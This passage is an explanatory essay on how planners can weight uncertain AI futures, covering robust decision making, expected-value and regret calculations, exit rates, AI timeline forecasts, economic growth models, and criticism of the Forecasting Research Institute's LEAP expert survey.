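*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposes a way to plan without first agreeing on the odds. In the usual approach, which the paper calls "predict-then-act", experts assign probabilities to the possible futures, and analysts then rank the policies by their average results. This works well for a narrow problem with good data, but badly under deep uncertainty, when decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on how the system behaves, how probable the inputs are, or how to value the results. People then tend to believe whichever expert's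 probabilities suit the policy they already wanted.

Robust decision making reverses the order. The analyst begins with a policy and looks for the futures in which it fails. In outline, she does the following:

1. She proposes a policy and defines what would count as failure.
2. She runs it through a large number of futures, often thousands, in which a computer varies every uncertain assumption.
3. She separates the futures in which the policy does well from those in which it fails, and looks for what the failures have in common.
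4. She changes the policy to cover those failures, if she can do so cheaply, and runs it again.
5. She reports the failures that remain and how probable they would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

Suppose a government proposes an emergency fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund pays for up to 100,000 training places a year and closes after five years. An analyst counts the fund as a failure if more than a tenth of these workers never get a place. She varies how many people lose their jobs each year and how many years the losses continue.

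In one future, 300,000 people lose their jobs in each of two years. The fund trains 500,000 of the 600,000 before it closes, so a sixth get no training. In another, 30,000 people lose their jobs each year for twenty years. The total is again 600,000, but the fund closes after training 150,000, so three-quarters get no training. The plan fails in both futures but far more badly in the slow one, which its designers probably never considered.

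The analyst therefore removes the closing date and lets the fund run until it has paid for 500,000 places. Now a sixth of the workers miss out in either future. If she raises the total to 540,000 places, the share falls to a tenth and the policy passes both tests. The policy still fails if more than 600,000 people lose their jobs overall, and in the sudden case some workers wait more than three years. The government can now ask whether the chance of more than 600,000 lost jobs is high enough to justify paying for more places, which is a much narrower question than how likely muddled stasis is.

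Lempert and colleagues use probabilities, but they distinguish between a probability offered as a fact about the world and one that merely summarises a comparison. An analyst can show, for instance, that policy A beats policy B if high climate sensitivity is more likely than low, without claiming to know which is more likely. In a study they describe, the choice of how fast to cut emissions in the near term depended mainly on the odds of severe damage and of a highly variable climate, and hardly at all on the other uncertainties examined. The researchers could therefore show policymakers which combinations of those two odds would justify abandoning the recommended strategy.

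The method uses more computing power and helps less when no cheap hedge exists. It also depends on the analyst's judgment in choosing the models, the range of each assumption and the policies to compare. Lempert and colleagues admit this and suggest that every reviewer should ask which plausible futures are missing. That question matters most for middle futures. If the analyst in the example had assumed that job losses would last at most five years, she would have missed the slow future, in which the fund does far worse.

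### One decision with and without weights

Suppose a precaution, such as an emergency system for shutting down dangerous AI, costs 3 units and saves 40 units in a rapid transition but nothing otherwise. If the probability of a rapid transition is *p*, the precaution saves 40*p* units on average. This exceeds its cost when *p* is above 7.5 per cent.

A retraining scheme costs 4 units whatever happens and returns 10 only in a slow future, where workers have time to use their new skills. If *q* is the probability of a slow future, the expected return is 10*q*, which exceeds the cost when *q* is above 40 per cent.

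Suppose the planner's advisers put *p* between 10 and 40 per cent and *q* between 30 and 80 per cent. They can stop arguing about the precaution, because it is worth taking at every value of *p* in their range and the weight on the middle does not affect it. The retraining scheme is easily justified if *q* is 80 per cent but not if it is 30 per cent, so a better estimate of *q* is worth some effort.

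She cannot get *q* by subtracting *p* from 100 per cent, because the futures also include a collapse, in which neither measure helps. If *p* is 20 per cent, *q* could be 75 per cent with a small chance of collapse or 35 per cent with a large one, and the retraining scheme is worth its cost only in the first case. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is therefore not enough for her to decide.

A single weight for all middle futures may not be enough either. Suppose the scheme brings 10 units of benefit under slow diffusion but only 2 under an early capability plateau, because fewer jobs change. If the planner gives these futures 50 and 20 per cent, the expected benefit is 5.4 units and the scheme is worthwhile. If she gives them 20 and 50 per cent, the expected benefit is 3 units and the scheme is not worthwhile, although the middle futures have a combined weight of 70 per cent in both cases.

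Money can also force a comparison between the two measures. If a collapse is negligible, so that *q* is 1 − *p*, and the budget covers only one of them, the precaution is the better buy when

40*p* − 3 > 10(1 − *p*) − 4,

which means when *p* is above 18 per cent. At 10 per cent the precaution is still worth having, with an expected gain of 1 unit, but retraining would gain 5. An official who proved only that the precaution passes its own test would have picked the wrong measure.

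Some decisions need a less precise probability because the planner can delay them. Suppose she spends 1 unit now to prepare the retraining scheme and launches it only if a slow future arrives. The late start reduces the benefit from 10 units to 8, but she pays the 4 units only when the scheme is useful. Preparing and waiting gains 4*q* − 1 on average, while starting at once gains 10*q* − 4. Waiting is the better choice when *q* is between 25 and 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent she should start at once, and below 25 per cent she should do neither. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that help for workers can wait for visible effects, provided that governments first build the means to deliver it, which takes years of legislation and administration.

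The planner could also plan without probabilities and choose the option that minimises her largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between the result of her choice and the best result she could have had in the future that occurred. The table leaves out the option to wait and the possibility of a collapse.

| Choice | Result in a rapid transition | Result in a slow future | Largest regret |
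|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Precaution only | +37 | −3 | 9 |
| Retraining only | −4 | +6 | 41 |
| Both | +33 | +3 | 4 |

For example, if she chooses only retraining and a rapid transition comes, she ends at −4 when she could have had +37, a regret of 41. Doing both gives the smallest maximum regret, 4 units. If collapse were also possible, that maximum would rise to 7, because in a collapse she would have spent 7 units for nothing, but doing both would still be the best choice under this rule. If she can afford only one measure, the precaution is the best choice under the rule.

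The planner can use this rule without giving the middle a weight, but she must include the middle in the scenario set. If she had considered only a rapid transition, the precaution alone would have had no regret and she would have dropped the retraining scheme. The rule also takes no account of how improbable a future is. With money for only one measure, a planner following it would still choose the precaution if a rapid transition had a one-in-a-thousand chance, although the precaution would then lose almost 3 units on average. She therefore still has to judge probabilities when deciding which futures are too unlikely to include.

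### When the stakes are extreme

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. If the precaution saved 4,000 units instead of 40, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.075 per cent, and hardly anyone could claim to know that the chance was lower. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. They compare AI-driven abundance with scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, either at once or later, and ask what a planner acting for everyone would pay to reduce the risk. They find that she would pay a great deal even if the probability were low, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if she could not remove the risk. This second result can change if extra wealth adds to human welfare without limit, because the gains from abundance may then outweigh the risk, but she would still pay a great deal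 to reduce it.

Their result supports spending on safety without an exact probability of extinction. It does not show that any particular programme reduces the danger, and the less likely a precaution is to work, the more probable the disaster must be to justify it. If the planner thinks the emergency shutdown would work only one time in ten, the break-even probability in the original example rises from 7.5 to 75 per cent. Sarma and colleagues raise the related objection that a planner who points to a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any expense, while the losses from excessive caution, such as inventions that nobody pursued, are hard to count.

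However large the loss in a takeoff, the retraining scheme is still worth its cost if *q* is above 40 per cent, as long as the department can afford both measures. If the two compete for money, the size of that loss can decide the matter by itself, so the planner should check the estimate as carefully as the probabilities. She needs a weight for a middle future when a decision is hard to reverse, cannot wait, and would change within the range of probabilities that her advisers consider reasonable. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) allows for imprecise or qualitative probabilities, and a range is enough for many decisions. If every adviser puts *q* above 50 per cent, it makes no difference to the retraining scheme whether the true figure is 55 or 85.

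## How to calculate a scenario's weight

A planner whose decision depends on *q* needs a figure for it. She can estimate how quickly states like the present one tend to end, combine forecasts of when a technology will arrive and how fast it will spread, count past cases, or run a computer model many times. Before using any of these methods, she has to define what the weight covers.

### Classes, stories and sums

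Suppose a planner puts the chance that AI stalls before 2035 at 30 per cent. She illustrates this scenario with a story in which investors withdraw after a share crash in 2028, AI stalls as a result, and the government responds with a retraining fund. She estimates that investor withdrawal causes 40 per cent of stalls, that 25 per cent of those withdrawals follow a 2028 crash, and that the government sets up the fund in half of those cases. The story's probability is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 1.5 per cent. The scenario keeps its weight of 30 per cent because it represents every way AI could stall.

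Strict definitions lower a scenario's weight. Muddled stasis requires three measures to stay within range for ten years. If each has a 70 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 34 per cent if they are independent and 70 per cent if they always move together. A rapid transition has fewer conditions to meet, so part of any gap between the two weights comes from how the scenarios are defined. It is fairer to compare all middle futures with all rapid transitions first, then divide the middle futures' weight among them.

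If every outcome fits exactly one scenario, the weights must add up to 100 per cent. When people judge each scenario separately, their total is often higher. Suppose a colleague gives 56 per cent to a rapid transition, 42 to slow diffusion, 28 to a plateau and 14 to a collapse, for a total of 140. Dividing each figure by 1.4 gives 40, 30, 20 and 10. But the colleague may have counted some futures twice, such as a stall followed by a takeoff, and rescaling would hide that overlap without removing it.

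Forecasts with dates need a similar conversion, because the probability of arrival "by 2035" includes the probability of arrival "by 2030". *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, splits one such forecast into separate periods. The forecast, by *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, is for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It implies a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. The next term has the highest figure, but Ord warns against planning only for it, as there is a 65 per cent chance that the AI arrives in another period.

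### Exit rates

An exit rate is the probability per year that a persisting state ends. If the rate *h* is constant, the state survives *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *h* is 5 per cent, the state has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years and a 21 per cent chance of surviving thirty.

A middle future can end in a rapid transition or a collapse, so the planner needs an annual probability for each. If she chooses 4 per cent for a rapid transition and 1 per cent for a collapse, the middle future has a 38 per cent chance of lasting the 19 years from 2026 to 2045. The other 62 per cent splits four to one, giving about 50 per cent for a rapid transition and 12 per cent for a collapse.

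She will rarely know the rate, and her uncertainty about it changes the answer. The table compares three beliefs about the rate, each averaging 8.5 per cent a year.

| Belief about the exit rate | Survives 10 years | Survives 19 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8.5 per cent | 41 per cent | 18 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Anywhere from 0 to 17 per cent, all equally likely | 47 per cent | 29 per cent | 19 per cent |
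| Either 2 or 15 per cent, equally likely | 51 per cent | 36 per cent | 28 per cent |

A planner who averages the rates before calculating survival will underestimate the middle future's chance of lasting. Suppose that in 50 possible worlds the middle future has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, and in another 50 it has a 15 per cent chance. After thirty years, it survives in about 27 of the first 50 and in fewer than one of the second 50. The high-rate worlds drop out early and cannot drop out again, but a planner who uses the average rate treats the stable worlds as moderately unstable and keeps counting losses at that rate.

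For the same reason, the effective exit rate falls over time. It starts at 8.5 per cent, but if the state has lasted ten years, the planner should put the probability of the low rate at about 81 per cent, which brings the effective rate down to 4.5 per cent. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) shows more generally that when two constant rates are mixed, the combined rate keeps falling towards the lower one. Weitzman (1998) reached the same conclusion about interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*.

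*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* shows how large an error can come from treating an estimated annual risk as fixed. If the chance of nuclear war is fixed at 5 per cent a year, the world has a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding it for a century. If 5 per cent is only a first estimate, which falls as peaceful years go by, that chance rises to 17 per cent. The 5 per cent rate is deliberately high to make the contrast clear. With more realistic inputs, switching from a fixed rate to a revisable estimate lowers the probability of war within a century from 76 to 57 per cent.

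*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) links this result to the observation that the longer a book or Broadway show has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The paper shows that this effect can appear even if the thing is not becoming more robust, because observers gradually learn that it was robust all along. The effect fades in the long run if the yearly rate of ending cannot be close to zero. If the planner is certain that at least 3 per cent of middle futures end each year, the chance of surviving another 30 years cannot exceed about 40 per cent, however long the state has already lasted.

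Some forecasters estimate survival from age alone. The astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969 and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. By his reasoning, something that has lasted *t* years has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *m*) of lasting at least *m* more. For AI, the result depends almost entirely on when the present state began. If it began with the release of ChatGPT about 4 years ago, it has a 17 per cent chance of lasting at least another 19 years. If it began with the first research programmes about 70 years ago, the chance is 79 per cent, and if it began with the steady economic growth of the past 150 years, it is 89 per cent. Ord notes that Gott's argument assumes that we know nothing else about the subject, and anyone planning for AI knows much more than its age.

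A constant rate also suits some dangers better than others. A reader commenting on the nuclear war essay distinguishes state risks, which continue for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which come with a particular change, and puts AI in the second group. If a rapid transition depends on AI taking over AI research, its probability may be tiny for years and then jump. Rising investment could also push the rate up gradually. If the rate starts at 2 per cent and rises by one point a year, the middle has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting 19 years, compared with 68 per cent at a constant 2 per cent. The planner should therefore ask whether anything is likely to raise the exit rate before she lowers it because of a quiet decade.

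### Arrival and spread

A planner who finds a single exit rate too crude can estimate separately when a technology will exist and how long it will take to spread. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates both in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. For the "diffusion gap", the time from when such AI exists until it actually does half of these jobs, he gives a 25 per cent chance of under 3 years and a 50 per cent chance of under 10.

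Alexander bases the ten-year figure on personal computers, which reached most jobs about twenty years after becoming invaluable for them, and on signs that AI is spreading faster. He attributes almost all the chance of a longer gap to regulation. He gives no upper quartile for the gap, because by then other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

These figures can be used to estimate how things might stand at the end of 2040, though the result is an illustration, not Alexander's own forecast. The calculation assumes that the date of arrival does not affect the length of the gap, that probabilities rise evenly between his figures, and that the gap has about a 57 per cent chance of being under 13 years. It assigns the entire first 25 per cent of his arrival probability to the end of 2027.

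| Capable AI arrives | Probability | Average chance that it is widely used by 2040 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25 per cent | 57 per cent | 14 points |
| 2028–2034 | 25 per cent | 47 per cent | 12 points |
| 2035–2040 | 14 per cent | 21 per cent | 3 points |
| After 2040 | 36 per cent | 0 | 0 |

AI would do at least half of knowledge work in 29 per cent of cases. In 35 per cent it would be available but not widely used, and in 36 per cent it would not yet be available. Replacing the assumed 57 per cent with any value from 50 to 61 per cent changes the 29 per cent only slightly, to between 27 and 30 per cent.

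The assumption that the two stages are independent matters much more. Fast progress might shorten both stages, because very capable AI could organise its own introduction. If the earliest arrivals always came with the shortest gaps, AI would be widely used by 2040 in 43 per cent of cases and available but not widely used in 21 per cent. Alternatively, firms and regulators might be unprepared for an early arrival but have years of practice with weaker systems before a late one. If the earliest arrivals always came with the longest gaps, AI would be widely used by 2040 in none of the cases and available but not widely used in 64 per cent. Neither extreme is realistic, but a planner who publishes only the 35 per cent figure would make slow diffusion look far better established than it is.

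The three results also do not match scenarios neatly. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields will follow within four years of AI that can do most knowledge work. If this gap is also independent of the others, only about 13 of the 35 points describe a 2040 without AI that smart. In the rest, AI could be transforming science or warfare while office work changes slowly, and the future might count as a rapid transition. Similarly, AI that can do 60 per cent of jobs would fall under "not yet available", even if it had already upended the economy.

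Adding stages can make the estimate worse if they overlap. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord expects even a superintelligent system to need six months to twenty years to become competent at senior jobs, depending on the job, because it would lack practical experience and trust. Alexander's gap already includes time to train AI for particular uses, so adding Ord's lag to it would count some of the delay twice.

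### Base rates and the choice of cases

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, but people can disagree widely about which cases are comparable. Davidson (2021) examined this problem for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, where he asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100.

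Davidson describes three stories about economic growth. The standard story is that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years and will keep growing in much the same way. The explosive growth story is based on a longer record, in which world growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. A simple curve that fits this record reaches infinite output by 2047. The ignorance story is that growth has risen sharply before for reasons nobody fully understands, so nobody should rule out another rise.

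The longer record can support opposite conclusions. It contains two tenfold increases in about 6,900 years. If such increases occur at a constant rate, the chance of another before 2045 is about 0.5 per cent. But the first took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the interval had kept shrinking in that proportion, the next increase would have taken about 40 years and come in the 1940s. It did not, which is some evidence against extending the pattern of shrinking intervals.

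Davidson's explanation is that the mechanism of growth changed. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children, which broke the loop. AI systems that could replace human workers and researchers might restore it, because higher output would pay for more such systems. A planner can therefore choose historical cases by asking what kept change slow in each and whether AI would remove it, which is a better test than the case's length or similarity to AI. The 150 years of steady growth are a good guide only if people remain essential to research.

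General-purpose technologies, which are used throughout the economy, are another common reference class. Steam power, electricity and computers each took decades to transform the economy, so none caused a rapid transition. Three cases are too few to put the probability that the next one will at zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates that probability as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* occurrences in *n* cases, which here is 1/5, or 20 per cent. With ten such technologies and no rapid transition, the estimate would be 8 per cent. The two figures differ only because the second list is longer, so they mainly show how little a handful of cases can establish. The class also leaves out technologies that people once expected to transform everything but that never did, so planners cannot use it to estimate how likely AI is to disappoint.

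Funders cut back on AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after it had fallen short of expectations. Given two slumps after two booms, Laplace's rule puts the probability of a slump after the current boom at 75 per cent. This is the probability of a fall in investment, not the weight of a lasting plateau, since research recovered both times. The earlier booms may also be a poor guide to the current one, because AI companies have far more customers now.

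Davidson tried to reduce the influence of the chosen period by giving both of his stories some weight. He put more on the standard story for the near future, because its data are more recent and reliable, and more on explosive growth over longer periods. That would favour the standard story in a plan to 2045. But he wrote before chatbots were widely used, so his method of weighting the two stories is more useful today than any odds taken from them.

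Before the planner looks up what happened in each case, she can limit her influence on the result by writing down her list of cases, what counts as the outcome and how long it may take to occur. She can then repeat the count with a second set of cases chosen by a colleague who disagrees with her. If the two results are 8 and 20 per cent, she can use that range. If they are 0.5 and 75 per cent, the two counts probably measure different outcomes.

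### Simulation

Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent for accelerating AI progress came from a simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges. To get weights from a simulation, the analyst classifies each run by the definitions in her scenario set. The share of runs that end in a rapid transition, for example, is that scenario's weight under the model.

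With 10,000 runs, chance alone would seldom move a weight by more than a percentage point. But more runs cannot correct a mistaken range or a missing equation, or produce a future that the equations do not allow.

Economic models often rule out futures in this way. Davidson looked at papers that project the world economy to 2100 and found that most of them treated technological progress as an input, typically at a constant rate. In these models, each additional machine adds less output than the last, so long-run growth per person depends on technology alone. If an analyst keeps the rate of technological progress within a narrow range near its historical value, no run can produce explosive growth or a technological standstill, however many times she runs the model.

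Models that explain where ideas come from allow a wider range of results. In one family of these models, ideas keep getting harder to find, so when population growth slows, the number of researchers and output per person grow more slowly too. Davidson considers such stagnation highly plausible. The same models can produce explosive growth if the analyst lets AI systems do the research. The analyst's assumption about the role of AI may therefore determine the result before she draws any random numbers. She should run both versions and state how much weight she gives each.

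Models of AI timelines can also leave out non-extreme futures if an analyst assumes that developers go as fast as the technology allows, without new laws, wars or public opposition. The resulting probabilities are conditional on that assumption, which readers easily forget.

A planner can adjust a model's results afterwards for possibilities the model leaves out. Suppose the model gives 60 per cent to a rapid transition and 40 per cent to a middle future. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that something outside the model seriously obstructs AI before 2045. If that happened, she would give 10 per cent to a rapid transition, 80 per cent to a middle future and 10 per cent to a collapse. The weight of a rapid transition is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50 per cent. The same calculation gives 48 per cent for a middle future and 2 per cent for a collapse. The 20 per cent is only her judgment,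 but leaving it out would mean assuming the chance was zero.

Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential AI forecasting models as critically as others test climate and economic models, by challenging their main assumptions, varying their inputs and comparing their predictions with events. Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their dates, so comparing them with events is hard for now. Until more have, a planner can at least check what share of a model's runs end in a plateau and which input would have to change to double that share. If no change to the inputs could produce a plateau, she can't use the model to weight one.

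### When the methods disagree

The planner should combine results only if they describe the same outcomes by the same date. The figures based on Alexander's forecast do not, because they concern knowledge work in 2040 rather than transitions by 2045, but she might use them to think about how to divide the middle. The other three methods could give her the following weights, where the judgment for the base rates is invented.

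| Method | Rapid transition | Middle future | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit rates of 4 and 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 38 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Base rates | 14 per cent | 80 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Simulation, after correction | 50 per cent | 48 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Average | 38 per cent | 55 per cent | 7 per cent |

Averaging the probabilities is a reasonable default. Ord similarly suggests, for expert forecasts of AI, that mixing the full distributions of three forecasters with very different expectations is a reasonable approach. Mixing distributions is better than averaging dates because it keeps the possibilities each expert expects. If one expert is sure of 2030 and another of 2060, the average date is 2045, when neither expects anything to happen.

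Equal shares are justified only if the methods rest on separate evidence. If the planner took her exit rates from the same historical cases as her base rates, she would count that history twice in the average, so she should treat the two as one method. She might also give the base rates more than a third of the weight for a plan to 2030 and less for one to 2060, following Davidson's advice about recent data and long periods.

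The average can also hide a disagreement that affects the decision. The retraining scheme was worth its cost if *q*, the probability of a slow future, was above 40 per cent. If *q* is the weight of the whole middle, it is well above 40 per cent using the base rates, slightly above using the simulation, and just below using the exit rates. Lowering the rapid-transition exit rate from 4 to 3.5 per cent would bring all three estimates above 40 per cent. The planner can therefore ask how confident she is of that half a percentage point instead of arguing about which method is best.

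She also has to decide how much weight to reserve for "none of these". The top level of her set needs no reserve, because every future has a rapid transition, a collapse or neither, but the middle does, because some middle futures are not plateaus, slow diffusion or muddled stasis. She can estimate the size of this reserve from the test in which outsiders wrote down outcomes for her colleagues to classify. If 4 of 22 middle futures fitted none of her named types, she might reserve 18 per cent of the middle, or 10 of its 55 points. This estimate is rough, because the sample is small and reflects what a few people happened to imagine. For a set of separate detailed stories, the reserve should be much larger and may well exceed the weight of all the stories together.

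The possibility that all the methods are wrong calls for a different adjustment, because a bad estimate does not make an unlisted outcome more likely. The planner would do better to publish the average with the range across methods, which for the middle is 38 to 80 per cent, and to check her decision at both ends of that range, than to move part of the weight towards an even split, as some planners would. Moving a fifth of the weight would raise collapse from 7 to 12 per cent simply because her set has three categories, and the figure would change again if she divided one of them.

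## How to ask experts and forecasters for weights

A planner can also ask AI experts for their weights, but the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. One of the largest surveys of AI experts asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and both the researchers who ran it and journalists misreported the result at first.

### The panel and its three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from LEAP's first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. FRI put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public, and asked everyone for reasons as well as numbers.

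In the first survey, FRI described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Quick improvements to existing technology | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
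| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Household robots | Can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help | Can do so in any American home without help | Can also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Self-driving cars | None can drive everywhere | Can go anywhere a human driver can | Also far safer than human drivers |

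FRI told respondents to consider what AI could do and ignore how widely people used it. An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a professional and cost no more. The answers therefore don't measure slow diffusion, because progress would count as rapid even if hospitals and courts refused to use highly capable AI.

FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than how likely each scenario was. It plans to hold that vote in December 2030 and score the forecasts against the result. The average expert expected 28 per cent of panellists to choose "slow" and 23 per cent to choose "rapid", leaving 49 per cent for "moderate".

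Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of slow and rapid progress, and summarised the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". Journalists repeated the mistake about chances. For example, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the 23 per cent as the experts' odds of rapid progress.

### No option for stagnation

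In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected to the three scenarios respondents could choose from. Even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress, and there was no "none of these" option, so someone who expected AI to stay roughly as it was in 2025 could not express that view. Bouchard suspected that the descriptions also influenced people's answers by suggesting that the slow scenario was the least anyone could reasonably expect.

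Bouchard described AI in the slow scenario as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and later guessed that it had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by 2030. Part of the evidence was that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. That comparison is weak, because a robot that loads the dishwasher in some homes with occasional help is much easier to build than a reliable, general one. The software part of the scenario also now looks modest. By February 2026, AI could complete half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, although test tasks are tidier than paid jobs.

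A LEAP author replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, since a panellist in a stagnant 2030 would choose "slow" as the nearest option. The author added that FRI had not designed the question to measure outcomes beyond the three scenarios, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range, and that longer surveys produce worse answers. FRI had tested a version with a section on current capabilities. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

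Those replies defend the survey as a whole, but they also confirm that a planner cannot get a weight for stagnation from this question. "Slow" covers both a complete halt in 2025 and five years of useful gains, so even if the 28 per cent were a probability, it could only be an upper limit on the chance of an early plateau. Because of the disagreement over whether AI had already reached "slow" in 2025, two experts with the same expectations for 2030 could also give different answers.

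Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, accepted that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped, but doubted that the wording had much effect. If respondents had thought the slow scenario too ambitious, he argued, they would have given it more than 28 per cent. Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of wording from one version of a question, since people could cite either a high or a low figure as proof that the wording had not swayed respondents. Bouchard is right, and FRI would have to give a second version to a random half of the panel to measure the effect.

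### A share of votes is not a probability

Bouchard also noticed that FRI had asked for a share of votes but reported a probability. The pseudonymous blogger titotal took up this point in detail in December 2025. The following example shows the problem, using invented numbers and a panel of 100.

| | Chance of slow progress | Votes for "slow" if progress is slow | Votes for "slow" otherwise | Expected votes for "slow" |
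|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 per cent | 80 | 15 | 28 |
| Expert B | 40 per cent | 55 | 10 | 28 |
| Expert C | 0 | – | 28 | 28 |

Expert A's figure is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 15, or 28 votes. Expert B thinks slow progress is twice as likely as Expert A does, but expects the panel to be less united about it. Expert C is certain that progress will not be slow, but expects 28 panellists to vote for slow progress anyway. All three give the same answer to FRI's question. A vote share equals a probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and correct.

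The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If FRI penalises the square of the error, Expert A should answer 28, the average. If it penalises the size of the error, she should answer 15, because that is by far the most likely result. According to titotal, FRI uses squared errors, but few respondents would work this out during a long survey.

FRI asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so FRI can check which forecasters were accurate. The economist Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that a panellist who stubbornly insists that progress is rapid can still give a useful prediction of what his colleagues will say. But as titotal replied, we cannot tell from a single answer how much reflects what someone expects of AI and how much reflects what he expects of his colleagues.

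FRI corrected the report in three places. For example, the report now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error concerned one of 18 questions, though that question was one of the few about AI progress in general.

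Correcting the report cannot fix errors in the answers themselves. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it as asking for the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. Others probably made similar mistakes, so the 28 per cent mixes vote shares and probabilities in unknown proportions, and a planner should not use it as a weight.

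### What LEAP found in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP's members about AI's long-term effects. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the main results. One question was about AGI, which FRI defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

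FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that such a system existed. This is better than asking for a vote share, which is not a probability. The median expert answered 80 per cent. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

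The date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. To remove that condition, a planner can multiply the probabilities by 0.8, which gives about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between the published dates, it is about 31 per cent by 2045 and reaches one half in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

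The remaining 69 per cent for 2045 is not the weight of a middle future, because AI could fall short of this demanding definition and still upend the economy, or meet it while companies were slow to use it. FRI also asked which factors could enable or block AGI by 2040 and when the rapid scenario might arrive, but its summary leaves out both results.

Another question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to compare technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24 per cent at level 9 and 11 per cent at level 10. That leaves 30 per cent for level 7 or below, compared with 34.5 per cent among superforecasters.

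This question allows for the possibility that AI disappoints and asks for probabilities, so neither criticism of the scenario question applies to it. The 30 per cent is therefore better evidence about modest futures than the 28 per cent from 2025. But the question measures only the size of AI's effect, so it cannot distinguish a plateau from slow diffusion, or a rapid transition from a slow one.

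The experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations since summer 2025. Among people who answered both surveys, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

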